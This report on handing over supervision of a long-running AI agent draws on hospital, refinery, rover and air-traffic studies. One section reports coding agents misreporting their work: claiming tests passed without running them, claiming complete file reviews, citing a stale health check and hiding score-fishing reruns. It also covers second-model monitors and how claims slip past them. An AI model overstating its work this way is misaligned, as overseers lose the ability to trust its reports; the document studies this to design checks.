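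## Checking the agent's summary against the record

Software can copy a blocker or a refusal into the state summary word for word, but the agent writes much of the rest. It may leave something out, describe something that never happened, or overstate what its work achieved. The outgoing supervisor watched at least part of the shift and might notice these errors, but the incoming supervisor, who saw none of it, can check the summary only against the log and the work itself.

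### AI-written notes in hospitals

Doctors have the same problem when a language model drafts their notes. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 1,600 patients admitted to a New York hospital through its emergency department. Fixed rules copied laboratory results, vital signs and medications into each handover note. Llama-2, a small model from 2023, wrote the history, the possible diagnoses and the plan.

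Three emergency physicians rated the model's notes and physicians' own notes for 50 of the patients. On five-point scales, the model's notes scored 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, compared with 4.36 and 4.50 for the physicians' notes. The raters found no error that would have threatened a life if left uncorrected. But they put the danger from missing information at the second most serious level in 8.7% of ratings, and the danger from faulty reasoning at that level in 7.3%. No physician's note received that rating for either problem.

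Automatic scoring reversed the order, giving the model's notes 0.69 and the physicians' 0.46 on a measure of how well a note agrees with the source records. The physicians probably scored lower because their notes included things they knew but had not entered in those records. A note can also agree with its sources and still omit what the next doctor needs. Current models are far more capable than Llama-2, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

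A year later, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reported on 100 summaries by GPT-4, another model from 2023. Only 10% contradicted the record, but 42% contained something with no basis in it and 47% omitted something relevant. A third had no errors. Most errors were minor, averaging 0.57 on a harm scale from 0 to 7, and 15 of the inventions merely filled gaps where the hospital had removed identifying details. The others often concerned the plan, such as appointments with specialists that nobody had arranged. In two summaries, GPT-4 gave an interim plan as the final one, an error that could easily occur in an agent's list of next actions.

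Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found that 1.47% were invented. If such errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has about a 36% chance of containing at least one, not far from the figure for GPT-4.

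Less experienced readers may be more likely to miss details that an AI has invented. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the invention, and the sixth, who was the least experienced, left it in. One case is weak evidence, but an incoming supervisor may miss inventions too, because they are new to the run.

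These models summarized what doctors and nurses had recorded. Researchers have found that agents summarizing their own work have a further tendency to report more success than the log supports.

### What agents report about their own work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the logs. In 37% of the reports, the log contradicted or did not support at least one claim. The published accuracy figures for the paper's automatic checker imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 individual claims used to test it were contradicted or unsupported.

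Agents that made false claims had usually done some real work. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent sent out a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for the previous version, which was still running. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an agent that reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files without running them.

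Agents also claim to have read things they have not. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested agents built on 12 models by asking them to review collections of files. A file counted as read if the agent had received even one line unique to that file. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 53% of those incomplete reviews the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough review difficult, so these rates would be too high for ordinary work. But stronger models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than weaker ones.

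A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. In the log, Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely. Both models described their methods in detail without disclosing that the methods had little effect.

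Some errors in an agent's summary are about its environment. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examines a session in which a coding agent reported that a project lacked a setup step for npm, a tool that installs software packages. The agent had already inspected the source code, which contained the step just before the installation command. An incoming supervisor who believed the report might have spent part of the shift fixing something that worked. An agent migrating a database could similarly report that an index or permission is missing when it exists.

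Newer models still sometimes misreport what they did. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot control, OpenAI's Astra wrongly reported success on 15% of its failed attempts, and two setups using Claude Opus did so on 27% and 34%. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 complaints from users that an agent had misstated its actions, about a tenth of the complaints it analyzed.

Agents seem to falsely claim success much less often when someone else can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) classified agents' closing messages in failed cases of simulated customer service. Agents claimed success in 45% of failures for an airline and 47% for a shop, but in only 3% for a telecom company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Only the telecom setting had such a customer, so other differences between the settings may explain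 part of the gap.

### What each check can catch

The fields that software fills in need the least checking, if the software reads the results of the agent's tools and ignores any status the agent sets. In AppWorld, a test in which agents do errands in simulated apps, the agent records its own success or failure in a database. Advani looked at failed runs by older models and found that the agent had recorded "success" in 76% of those with a recorded status. For the migration, the software should count the rows in both databases itself.

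Each claim in an agent's entries can link to the log, as the numbers in the hour-24 note do. A claim without a link then stands out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claimed result to the action that verified it. Such a link would make clear what "billing table copied" means.

A link may also lead to real evidence about something other than the claim, as with the health check of the old version. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether the evidence is for the item and version named in the claim, and under what conditions the agent obtained it. Showing the original output beside the claim helps. One agent reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line giving the number of files checked. That line showed that the checker had run, but not whether it had found errors.

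Links cannot show what a summary leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports referred to about one action in eleven, with a median of four claims for 59 actions. Most omissions do not matter. To find those that do, the supervisor can have software list every action that changed something outside the run, then check that the summary accounts for each one. For the run of 98 actions mentioned earlier, the list would have had two entries.

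Rerunning a test exposes results that were false from the start or are now out of date. The supervisor or separate software should start the rerun so that the result does not come through the agent. For a large table, comparing a few thousand random rows may be enough during a shift change.

Rerunning a test does not reveal problems that the test doesn't cover. One of Yang and colleagues' agents tested a plugin, an add-on to a larger program, using a stand-in for that program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. When the user tried it, the program hung. The test would have passed again if someone had rerun it. A rerun would not reveal the missing time zones in the migration either, so someone has to compare a few dates in both databases.

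A second model can compare every claim with the log, which no supervisor has time to do. Yang and colleagues' checker, built on GPT-6 Astra, looks for evidence about each claim in a report. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims that the researchers had identified, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they instead asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct.

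Other attempts went worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a smaller model to judge whether the log supported each of 99 claims. It accepted 67% of them, while a person who read the same material accepted 36%. Advani asked models whether an agent had completed its whole task. Given one real and one false success, the best model would have picked out the false one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages misled the models. These results favor checking individual claims against the log over grading the run as a whole.

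The second model can also check the summary for gaps. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (Conway, Hada and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on 203 invented nursing handovers that two nurses had labeled. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 at detecting which checklist items a handover covered. It scored only 0.41 at finding uncertain statements, such as "I think" or "later today", but the nurses rarely agreed on which statements those were. It scored 0.84 when it had to find only facts that the speaker said they did not know. A model could therefore flag that a summary has no entry under blockers, but the supervisor should personally read the hypothesis and the open worries.

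### How many claims to check by hand

Supervisors can check some claims themselves, chosen at random. If a share *p* of the claims is false and the supervisor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are false, checking 20 claims gives a 64% chance of finding at least one false one, and checking 45 gives a 90% chance.

| Share of claims that are false | 10 checks | 20 checks | 45 checks | Checks needed for 90% |
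|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 230 |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 90% | 45 |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99% | 11 |

The last row is close to the rate in Yang and colleagues' sample. If an agent is that unreliable, a supervisor will discover it within a few minutes. Rare errors are much harder to find. At two minutes each, 230 checks would take most of an eight-hour shift.

The formula assumes a large pool of claims, but a state summary may contain fewer than 20. It is more useful for the long lists behind a summary, such as the 212 mismatched addresses, of which the agent read 20. If 5% of the 212 were real errors, a random sample of 20 would miss them all about a third of the time. If 20 random checks found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, or about 30 addresses. Nothing in the note indicates that the agent chose its 20 at random. If it read the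 first 20 on the list, they might all come from the same old batch of records.

A supervisor who finds one false claim in the summary still doesn't know where any others are, and should check all claims of the same kind or have the software rebuild that part of the summary from the log.

### Why irreversible actions come first

Random sampling gives a misspelled street name and a deleted table the same chance of being checked. It also rarely catches the actions that matter most, because there are so few of them. Of the 355,942 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, 0.3% were commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A random sample of 45 actions would include at least one of these commands only about 14% of the time.

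Supervisors should therefore check every claim that an irreversible action depends on, and sample the rest. Yang and colleagues likewise advise matching the depth of a check to the decision it supports. The same claim can need more checking later in a run. The company can repair a badly copied table by copying it again, but only until the agent deletes the old records. The claim that eight tables match therefore needs only a brief check at hour 24, but before the deletion someone other than the agent should start a full comparison.

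Some random checks are still worthwhile, because a supervisor who looks only where they expect trouble will not learn about errors anywhere else.

### Whether AI review only moves the trust

If a supervisor cannot trust one model's account of what happened, it seems odd to rely on a second model to check it. The second model can also make mistakes, possibly the same ones, and people may see only what it selects. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50.

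The objection is strongest when the second model gives only a verdict. Yang and colleagues' checker also returns the claim, the evidence and its reasons, so a supervisor can confirm an alarm by reading a few lines of the log and rely on those rather than on the checker's verdict.

That does not help with false claims the second model lets through. In Yang and colleagues' test, 3.3% of the claims that raised no alarm were unfaithful, compared with about 20% of all claims. A supervisor can estimate how many false claims get through by checking a sample of those that passed, but at a rate of 3.3%, it takes about 68 checks for a 90% chance of finding one. A company could pool the checks from many shifts, and could test the second model with planted errors, as it can test supervisors.

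A model from another company may be less likely to share the agent's blind spots. The lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study came from the same family as most of the agents it judged. Yang and colleagues used the same collection of sessions, most of them with Claude, and their more accurate checker was an OpenAI model. But the judge and the checker also differed in capability and instructions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the family mattered.

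The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. A second model reduces the number of false claims that reach the supervisor, and the supervisor can measure that reduction. But the second model should not be the only check on a claim that would permit an irreversible action.

### Checking the note at hour 24

At 8 a.m. on the second day, the migration agent is about to compare the orders table, which will take about two hours and change nothing. After that it plans to correct the 212 addresses. The incoming supervisor can use those two hours to make the following checks in order.

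| Entry in the note | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40 customers whose records the agent must not alter | Open the legal department's ticket and compare its customer numbers with the attached list. | The agent supplied the list and will soon edit the same table. |
| 212 addresses differ only in formatting | Read 20 more, chosen at random by software. | The agent read only 20, and the outgoing supervisor suspects real errors. |
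| Old dates have no time zone | Look at ten such dates in both databases. | The comparison cannot detect this error. |
| 8 tables copied and compared | Open log entry 6310 and confirm that it covers all eight tables. | The full check can wait until shortly before the deletion. |

If the ticket names a customer who is missing from the list, or if any of the 20 addresses is a real error, the supervisor should stop the agent from making the corrections until someone has gone through all 212.

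## The briefing between outgoing and incoming supervisors

The two supervisors should talk before the outgoing one leaves, because the incoming supervisor may misunderstand a true statement in the note, as happened with the logbook entry at Texas City. Comparing the note with the log can expose a false statement by the agent, but only someone who knows what the writer meant can notice such a misunderstanding.

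### What conversation adds to a written note

*The importance of the verbal shift handover report* (Randell, Wilson and Woodward, 2011) describes 48 handovers observed on three English hospital wards. In one, the outgoing nurse said that a patient needed a repeat echo, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The incoming nurse disagreed, and neither gave way, so they took out the patient's record, where a doctor had written that the patient did not need another scan. The incoming nurse had read this before the handover.

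On another ward, an outgoing doctor discovered her own mistake. During the night she had heard that a newly admitted patient's mother was upset, but nobody had given her the patient's name. She went to the ward and asked about the patient with the upset mother, and a nurse told her that the patient and mother were both asleep. As she described the case the next morning, she realized that the nurse must have meant someone else.

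Patients sometimes joined in when nurses handed over at the bedside. One outgoing nurse said a patient was waiting for a 24-hour heart recording, and the patient replied that he was already wearing the device.

Supervisors of an agent can create the same opportunities. An incoming supervisor who has read the note beforehand can disagree with what the outgoing one says. During the briefing, the supervisors can also ask the agent what it is doing now, giving it the role the patient has at the bedside. Its answer may correct an outgoing supervisor whose information is an hour old. If the two accounts conflict, the supervisors should check the log, as the nurses checked the record, because the agent may be wrong.

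Randell and colleagues did not count how often conversation corrected errors or introduced them. The mistaken claim about the heart scan was made in conversation, and a nurse who had not read the record might have believed it. In the experiment with five successive handovers, doctors who relied on speech alone lost nearly all the information. Conversation should therefore supplement the written note, not replace it.

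Parke and Mishkin (2005), in *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication*, reached the same conclusion after reviewing practice in fields such as nuclear power, air traffic control and spacecraft operations. Every guideline they found recommended talking face to face, and they advise using a written checklist or log as well. Like Adamson and colleagues, they blame handover errors on differing mental models, and they add that a speaker's tone conveys confidence or doubt. According to the hour-24 note, some of the 212 mismatched addresses look like real errors. A reader can't tell from this whether the writer suspects three or fifty, but can ask in a face-to-face briefing.

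On the children's surgical ward that Randell and colleagues observed, incoming nurses mostly listened and asked few questions. A briefing therefore needs a step that requires the incoming supervisor to speak.

### The five steps of I-PASS

The most widely studied hospital method with such a step is I-PASS, named after the initials of its five parts. For example, a patient who has just had surgery on a broken shin could develop a dangerous build-up of pressure in the leg muscles.

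The outgoing doctor begins with *illness severity*, saying whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher" who could get worse. This patient is a watcher, so the incoming doctor knows to listen closely. The *patient summary* follows, with the reason for admission, what has happened since, and the current plan. The *action list* sets out what the incoming doctor has to do and when, such as examining the leg every two hours.

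In the next step, *situation awareness and contingency plans*, the outgoing doctor describes what could go wrong and what to do about it, preferably as an if-then statement such as "If the pain gets worse despite medication, call the surgeon immediately." In the last step, *synthesis by receiver*, the incoming doctor reads the information back and can ask questions.

Ordinary handovers often cover the first three parts in some form but usually leave out the last two, which are the most useful for an agent run. A note can list the agent's planned actions, but the outgoing supervisor has to say what they would do if the plan failed, and only the incoming supervisor can show what they have understood.

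### What happened when hospitals adopted I-PASS

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the best-known test, at nine hospitals that treat children. Researchers counted errors across 10,740 admissions, for six months before the hospitals introduced I-PASS and six months afterward. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and cases of preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

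The study had no control group, so other improvements at the hospitals could have contributed. The rate of unpreventable harm barely changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions), which suggests that patients were about as ill in both periods and that the researchers counted harm the same way. But another safety program running at the same time could still have reduced preventable harm alone. The nurses who collected the data knew whether I-PASS had started, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not.

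Handovers became more complete at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, while medication errors, which made up half of the total before I-PASS, hardly changed. This may be because a briefing can correct a misunderstanding of what is happening more easily than a slip in writing a prescription.

Besides introducing the five steps, the hospitals gave residents a two-hour workshop and role-play practice, had senior doctors watch real handovers and give feedback, and put up posters as reminders of the method. The study cannot separate the effect of the five steps from that of the training. A company that only prints the steps on a form should not expect the same results.

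The same group later extended the program to 32 hospitals, most of them treating adults or children on general wards. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, found that doctors reported 47% less harm from poor handovers afterward. Major cases fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year, and minor cases from 17.5 to 9.3. Observers rated the read-back as very good or excellent in 83% of handovers, up from 31%.

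This study had no control group either, and both the observers and the doctors knew when the program had begun. The doctors returned only 59% of their surveys. Six of the researchers own shares in a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS, though they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no connection to the company.

Other researchers have found better handovers without better results for patients. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) adapted the written part of I-PASS for bone and joint surgery at two hospitals. After 18 months, eight of the nine elements they tracked appeared more often in the notes. But among 1,984 patients, they found no significant change in readmissions, infections, blood clots or delirium. These outcomes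 depend on much more than handovers, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. The researchers also didn't check whether the elements in the notes were accurate, only whether they were there.

Randomized trials have been no more encouraging. Six children's intensive care units in Argentina adopted I-PASS in random order. Their handovers improved, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both with and without the program. The confidence interval ran from 26% less harm to 34% more, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

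Tam, Nijjar and colleagues tested a different structured method in Vancouver (*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, 2018). They randomly chose nine of 18 ward teams to receive 45 minutes of training and a fixed time and quiet place for face-to-face handovers. The trained teams handed over more patients to the night doctor, 62.9 per 1,000 patient-nights compared with 46.9 for the other teams. Reviewers found errors in the care of 4.8% of the patients handed over by the trained teams and 4.1% of those handed over by the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

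The Vancouver trial provides little evidence about the value of meeting in person, because the trained teams did so for only 49% of their handovers, compared with 38% for the others. The trained teams did most of the rest by phone, so setting a time and place evidently does not ensure that both people turn up.

The wider literature cannot settle the question. *Daily handover in surgery*, a review of 41 studies of surgical handovers, found that 93% of the studies only compared results before and after a change.

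Training in a structured method reliably changes what people say during a handover. It may also reduce harm, but the large reductions were reported in uncontrolled studies by the people who developed I-PASS. A company supervising agents still has good reason to try the method, since it takes a few minutes per shift. It should expect the least visible benefit where other protections already work, such as a database that blocks unauthorized deletions.

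### A refinery experiment with a structured logbook

Hospital studies seldom measure what the incoming person has understood. Plocher, Yin and colleagues measured this in *Effective Shift Handover* with ten pairs of operators from a refinery in Durban, South Africa. On a simulator, one operator dealt with a power failure or a burst steam line, shut the unit down, and briefed the other, who had to restart it. The two then swapped roles for the other emergency.

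For the first handover, each pair used the refinery's ordinary logbook, which had broad headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". For the second, they used a logbook that included a detailed checklist. If they had nothing to report under a heading, they had to say so.

| Measure | Ordinary logbook | Structured logbook |
|---|---|---|
| Expected items that the outgoing operator recorded | 57% | 76% |
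| Items that the incoming operator recalled after the briefing | 42% | 51% |
| Later questions about the first shift that the incoming operator answered correctly | 49% | 56% |
| Length of the briefing | 280 seconds | 324 seconds |

Only the difference in what operators recorded is statistically significant by the usual standard. The p-values for the other three lie between 0.11 and 0.13, so chance alone would produce differences that large about one time in eight. Plocher and colleagues described results up to a lenient threshold of 0.15 as marginally significant.

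The structured logbook also always came second, because operators who had already seen its detailed headings might have remembered them while using the ordinary logbook. But the person who gave the second briefing had just received the first one and answered the researchers' questions about it, so they had a good idea of what a successor would need. Practice may therefore explain part of the improvement. A consortium led by Honeywell paid for the study, three of the five authors worked for the company, and the operators used its logbook software.

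Even with the better logbook, incoming operators with a median of 20 years in operations remembered only about half of the items when tested right after the briefing. A supervisor should therefore keep the note open throughout the shift and use the conversation for the points that would do the most damage if misunderstood. The rule about stating "nothing to report" is also worth copying, because an empty field for blockers could mean either that there are no blockers or that nobody checked.

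### How the Mars rover teams handed over

The teams that operated NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers in 2004 are the closest precedent for shifts of people supervising a distant machine. Each solar-powered rover sent its data to Earth in the Martian afternoon and powered down overnight while people planned its next day. According to Parke and Mishkin, the planning initially took about 18 hours and three shifts. The first shift analyzed the data, and the other two prepared and checked the commands.

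The first two shifts overlapped by about three hours. The first shift briefed the second, and then most people from both attended a two-hour meeting of about 66 people, where scientists and engineers decided what the rover should do next. The second shift therefore heard the news from Mars twice. Before going home, the first shift learned the reasons for the rover's activities the next day, which prepared them to interpret the data it sent back. Later, the second and third shifts held an hour-long face-to-face handover and reviewed the finished plan together.

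Parke and Mishkin advise people to hand over problems, hypotheses and intent, not just a list of events. They cite two nursing studies in which this gave the incoming staff a more accurate picture. In the migration, "I restarted the old database at 1:55" is an event. A more useful account would be "The old database stalled. Either my restart or the smaller batches fixed it, and I want to keep the batches small until we know which."

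The change from the third shift to the first was harder to arrange because the original schedule left no overlap between them, as Bass, Wales and Shah (2004) report in *Choosing Mars-Time*. Managers found this unacceptable and scheduled key staff so that someone could hand over face to face at every change of shift. The third shift also left a structured report online.

That report came from Mars Pathfinder, a smaller mission in 1997 that relied on it much more heavily. From the 31st to the 85th Martian day, the report was the only contact between the two shifts. It described the day's plan, the command details, and anything else the outgoing team wanted the next shift to know. Parke and Mishkin say that it worked very well, but they give no error counts, and Mishkin worked at the laboratory that ran both missions. The Pathfinder shifts had also met in person for the first 30 days, so they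 knew the routine and each other before they depended on a document.

Neither mission compared different kinds of handover, so the rovers can serve as an example but can't show which kind works best. They also differed from agents in ways that made handovers easier. A sleeping rover did not change its plans during an hour-long meeting, but a working agent might. The rover teams also wrote the plans themselves, while an agent chooses many of its own steps. An agent's outgoing supervisor therefore has to explain both their own intentions and what they believe the agent intends.

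### A briefing for the migration

The supervisors can hold the 8 a.m. briefing on the second day without pausing the agent, because it is only comparing the orders table. The incoming supervisor has already read the hour-24 note.

The supervisors need to agree on what the severity labels in the first step mean. The surgical teams in Stenquist and colleagues' study labeled only 1.6% of their patients as watchers, which the researchers thought was too few, and the label has no established formal definition. A label that people almost never use gives the listener little information. For an agent run, "steady" could mean that the agent will do only familiar work that it can easily reverse. "Watch" could mean that it will soon change something important or that a supervisor has an unresolved worry, and "unstable" could mean that something is failing now.

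In this script, the incoming supervisor speaks only in the last row.

| Step | Words |
|---|---|
| Severity | "Watch. At about ten, the agent will start changing customer records." |
| Summary | "Eight of the 14 tables are copied and checked. Orders is copied, and the agent is comparing it now. The old database stalled at 1:50. I restarted it and then the agent cut the batch size, so we don't know which helped." |
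| Actions | "Before ten, check the list of 40 customers against the legal department's ticket, and read 20 of the 212 addresses that don't match. Billing has to wait until tonight's invoices have gone out." |
| What could go wrong | "If any of those 20 is a real error, stop the corrections. If the old database stalls again, pause the agent and call the database team before you restart anything. If the agent asks to delete old records, refuse. Only the data protection officer can approve that." |
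| Read-back | "The agent is comparing orders. At ten it fixes the addresses, which are only formatting. Before that, I check the 40 customers. Billing waits for the invoices. If the database stalls, I pause the agent and call. No deletions without the officer." |

Most of the read-back is correct, but the incoming supervisor has treated the agent's hypothesis about the addresses as fact and left out the task of reading 20 of them. The outgoing supervisor can now say that some of the addresses looked like real errors and that nobody has checked. The incoming supervisor then restates that part.

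The note included the worry about the addresses, and the script also mentions possible errors. If the outgoing supervisor had asked, "Is that clear?", the incoming supervisor would probably have said yes. Repeating the briefing word for word would not have exposed the mistake either. The incoming supervisor has to restate the briefing in their own words, and the outgoing supervisor has to listen for omissions as well as errors.

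The script takes less than two minutes, which leaves most of a ten-minute briefing for questions. The incoming supervisor could ask what the outgoing one would check first if they were staying, or which part of the agent's explanation they trust least. Parke and Mishkin's checklist makes both people equally responsible for the handover, so an incoming supervisor who doesn't understand something shouldn't wait for a colleague to notice. The checklist also calls for a longer briefing when misunderstandings are most likely, such as when the incoming supervisor has been away for several days.

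The outgoing supervisor stays in charge after the briefing, until a separate, formal transfer of authority.

### When the supervisors cannot meet

Supervisors in different countries can usually still brief each other live. If a company keeps someone on duty around the clock, one shift ends when the next begins, so both people are working at the handover. They can hold the briefing by video, with the note and the log on a shared screen. Randell and colleagues cite a study in which hospital staff seemed to ask more clarifying questions when they could see the written summary on the wall.

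A gap between shifts makes it hard for the supervisors to talk. Suppose one finishes at 5 p.m. in New York and the next starts at 8 a.m. in London, which is 3 a.m. in New York. For the ten hours in between, the company should pause the agent or restrict it to work it can easily reverse. The outgoing supervisor also needs to write a fuller note than usual, with the problems, hypotheses and intentions they would otherwise explain aloud. Parke and Mishkin recommend arranging beforehand how the incoming supervisor can get answers, by phone, by email or from a third person.

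A hospital in Atlanta tried replacing the spoken briefing with an I-PASS note in the patient's record and a chat message to the next doctor. Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, report that 79% of the staff who answered a survey were satisfied with handovers, but that staff used the note only 45% of the time and abandoned it when the pilot ended. In interviews with 13 staff, some complained about having to fill in the note even for patients who were doing well, and suspected that the night staff did not read it.

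Many staff preferred chat messages, and several valued them as a "closed loop" because the recipient could reply. But messages piled up, and staff couldn't easily tell which were urgent. For supervisors who look after many runs, this suggests writing a full briefing only for runs marked "watch" or "unstable" and requiring a reply to each briefing.

The incoming supervisor should reply with a written read-back before taking over, and someone who knows the run then has to check it. If the outgoing supervisor is asleep, a lead whose shift spans the gap could check it, much as the rover managers placed key staff to cover their own gap.

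The agent would be a poor replacement for that person. It could point out that the number of finished tables was wrong, but it would confirm that the 212 addresses differ only in formatting, because that was its own hypothesis. It also has no access to concerns the outgoing supervisor never wrote down.

If no such colleague is available, the outgoing supervisor can leave a few questions with sealed answers. For example, the question might be "Are the address differences only formatting?" and the answer "Unknown. I suspect some are real errors." The incoming supervisor answers each question before opening the sealed answer. Nobody seems to have tested this method, and it can expose only misunderstandings that the outgoing supervisor anticipated. The incoming supervisor should therefore not approve any irreversible action until the two supervisors have spoken.

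## Transferring authority without a gap or an overlap

At the end of the 8 a.m. briefing, both supervisors know enough to run the migration, and each could think the other is doing so. If the outgoing supervisor goes home while the incoming one is still getting coffee, the agent's next request waits with nobody responsible for answering it. Authority can also overlap if both stay in charge. The outgoing supervisor, still logged in, tells the agent to leave the 212 addresses alone, and the incoming one tells it to go ahead. Both seem entitled to give orders, and the agent may follow whichever message came later.

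According to *Transfer of Control*, exactly one air traffic control unit must be in control of a flight at any time, which rules out both a gap and an overlap in authority. It warns against confusing transfer of control with transfer of communication, when the pilot starts talking to a different controller. Similarly, a person who can send messages to an agent does not necessarily have the right to approve its actions.

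*The Handover-Takeover Process (Operational ATC Positions)* lists what goes wrong when one controller replaces another. A gap in authority is more likely when the two controllers have too little time together or the outgoing one is in a hurry to leave, while an overlap is more likely when the incoming one is in a hurry to take control. Friendly conversation can also interrupt the formal transfer.

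### How air traffic controllers relieve each other

American air traffic controllers follow a four-step procedure whenever one takes over a position from another, including for breaks. The procedure is in *Air Traffic Control* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration's order JO 7110.65, which prescribes how controllers do their work.

The incoming controller begins with a *preview*. They read the status displays for equipment and procedures, listen to the radio, watch the traffic, and then say they are ready for the briefing. In AVweb's *Changing Of The Guard*, a working controller compares the preview to a pilot listening to the recorded airport information before calling the tower. The preview keeps routine facts out of the briefing. It also gives the incoming controller their own picture of the traffic, so they can notice if the briefing contradicts it.

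In the *verbal briefing*, the outgoing controller covers the weather, the traffic, which aircraft are in radio contact, and anything the displays do not show, such as abnormal equipment. The incoming controller asks questions and must resolve any doubts before accepting the position. Both controllers are equally responsible for a complete briefing. Since July 2026 the order has also required them to use their facility's checklist, on paper or on a screen. The FAA warns that major problems occur when people rely heavily on memory.

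The third step is the *assumption of responsibility*. The incoming controller says or otherwise indicates that they have taken over, and the outgoing controller then releases the position and notes the time. This prevents a gap, because the outgoing controller stays in charge until the incoming one takes over, and an overlap, because both know when authority moved.

The outgoing controller stays for a *review*. They go through the checklist, displays and notes again, tell the new controller about anything they left out, and watch to see whether the new controller needs help. Meanwhile, the new controller verifies what they have learned. This catches omissions while the person who can correct them is still in the room. At Texas City, by contrast, the day supervisor arrived after the night shift had left.

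Under the order, both people should avoid rushing and take extra care when several controllers change at once or when one takes over two positions. A company should take the same care when a night supervisor takes over several runs from different colleagues. The order provides no data on how well the procedure works, and controllers still make errors soon after a relief.

### The Nogales crash and mismatched settings

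A transfer can also fail when everyone knows who is in charge. On 25 April 2006, an unmanned Predator B that US Customs and Border Protection used to patrol the border crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, injuring nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency, explains how a change of controls stopped the engine.

The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, while a second person operated the camera from the other. Each console had the same lever. On the console controlling the aircraft, the lever's forward position supplied fuel to the engine and its middle position cut the fuel off. On the console controlling the camera, the lever adjusted the iris and usually stayed in the middle.

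During the flight, the pilot's console froze, so he moved control to the camera console. He did not consult the checklist, which required matching the levers on the two consoles first. The camera console's lever was in the middle position, which shut off the fuel when control moved.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why. The second console's main display did not show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it, and the system used one warning tone for every fault. The aircraft switched to battery power and shut down its satellite link, among other systems. It then descended until the ground station lost contact. The Board believes the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognized the problem.

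At Nogales, one pilot changed consoles, so this was not a handover between two people. The Board also blamed the absence of a required flight instructor, and named repeated unresolved console failures among the contributing factors. But the same design had caused trouble in 2004, when a similar Coast Guard aircraft's engine stopped after a change of operating positions and the crew restarted it. After Nogales, designers proposed blocking any transfer while the levers were in different positions. The Board could not judge the change because it had not received the details.

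Two supervisors of the same agent may use different settings. One may require approval for every change to the customer records, while another, used to a less sensitive project, allows such changes automatically. When the first hands over to the second, the agent could gain permissions that nobody decided to grant. The software should therefore compare the two supervisors' settings and block the transfer until they match or the incoming supervisor has accepted each difference. It should also compare their alerts, so that the incoming supervisor doesn't miss warnings the outgoing one would have seen.

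### Transfers during a live software incident

Software companies keep engineers on call to repair failures at any hour. GitLab's *Handoffs and Continuity* sets rules for a team that handles login, permissions and the security of GitLab's software-building systems. Responsibility passes between Asia-Pacific, Europe and the Americas every eight hours on weekdays.

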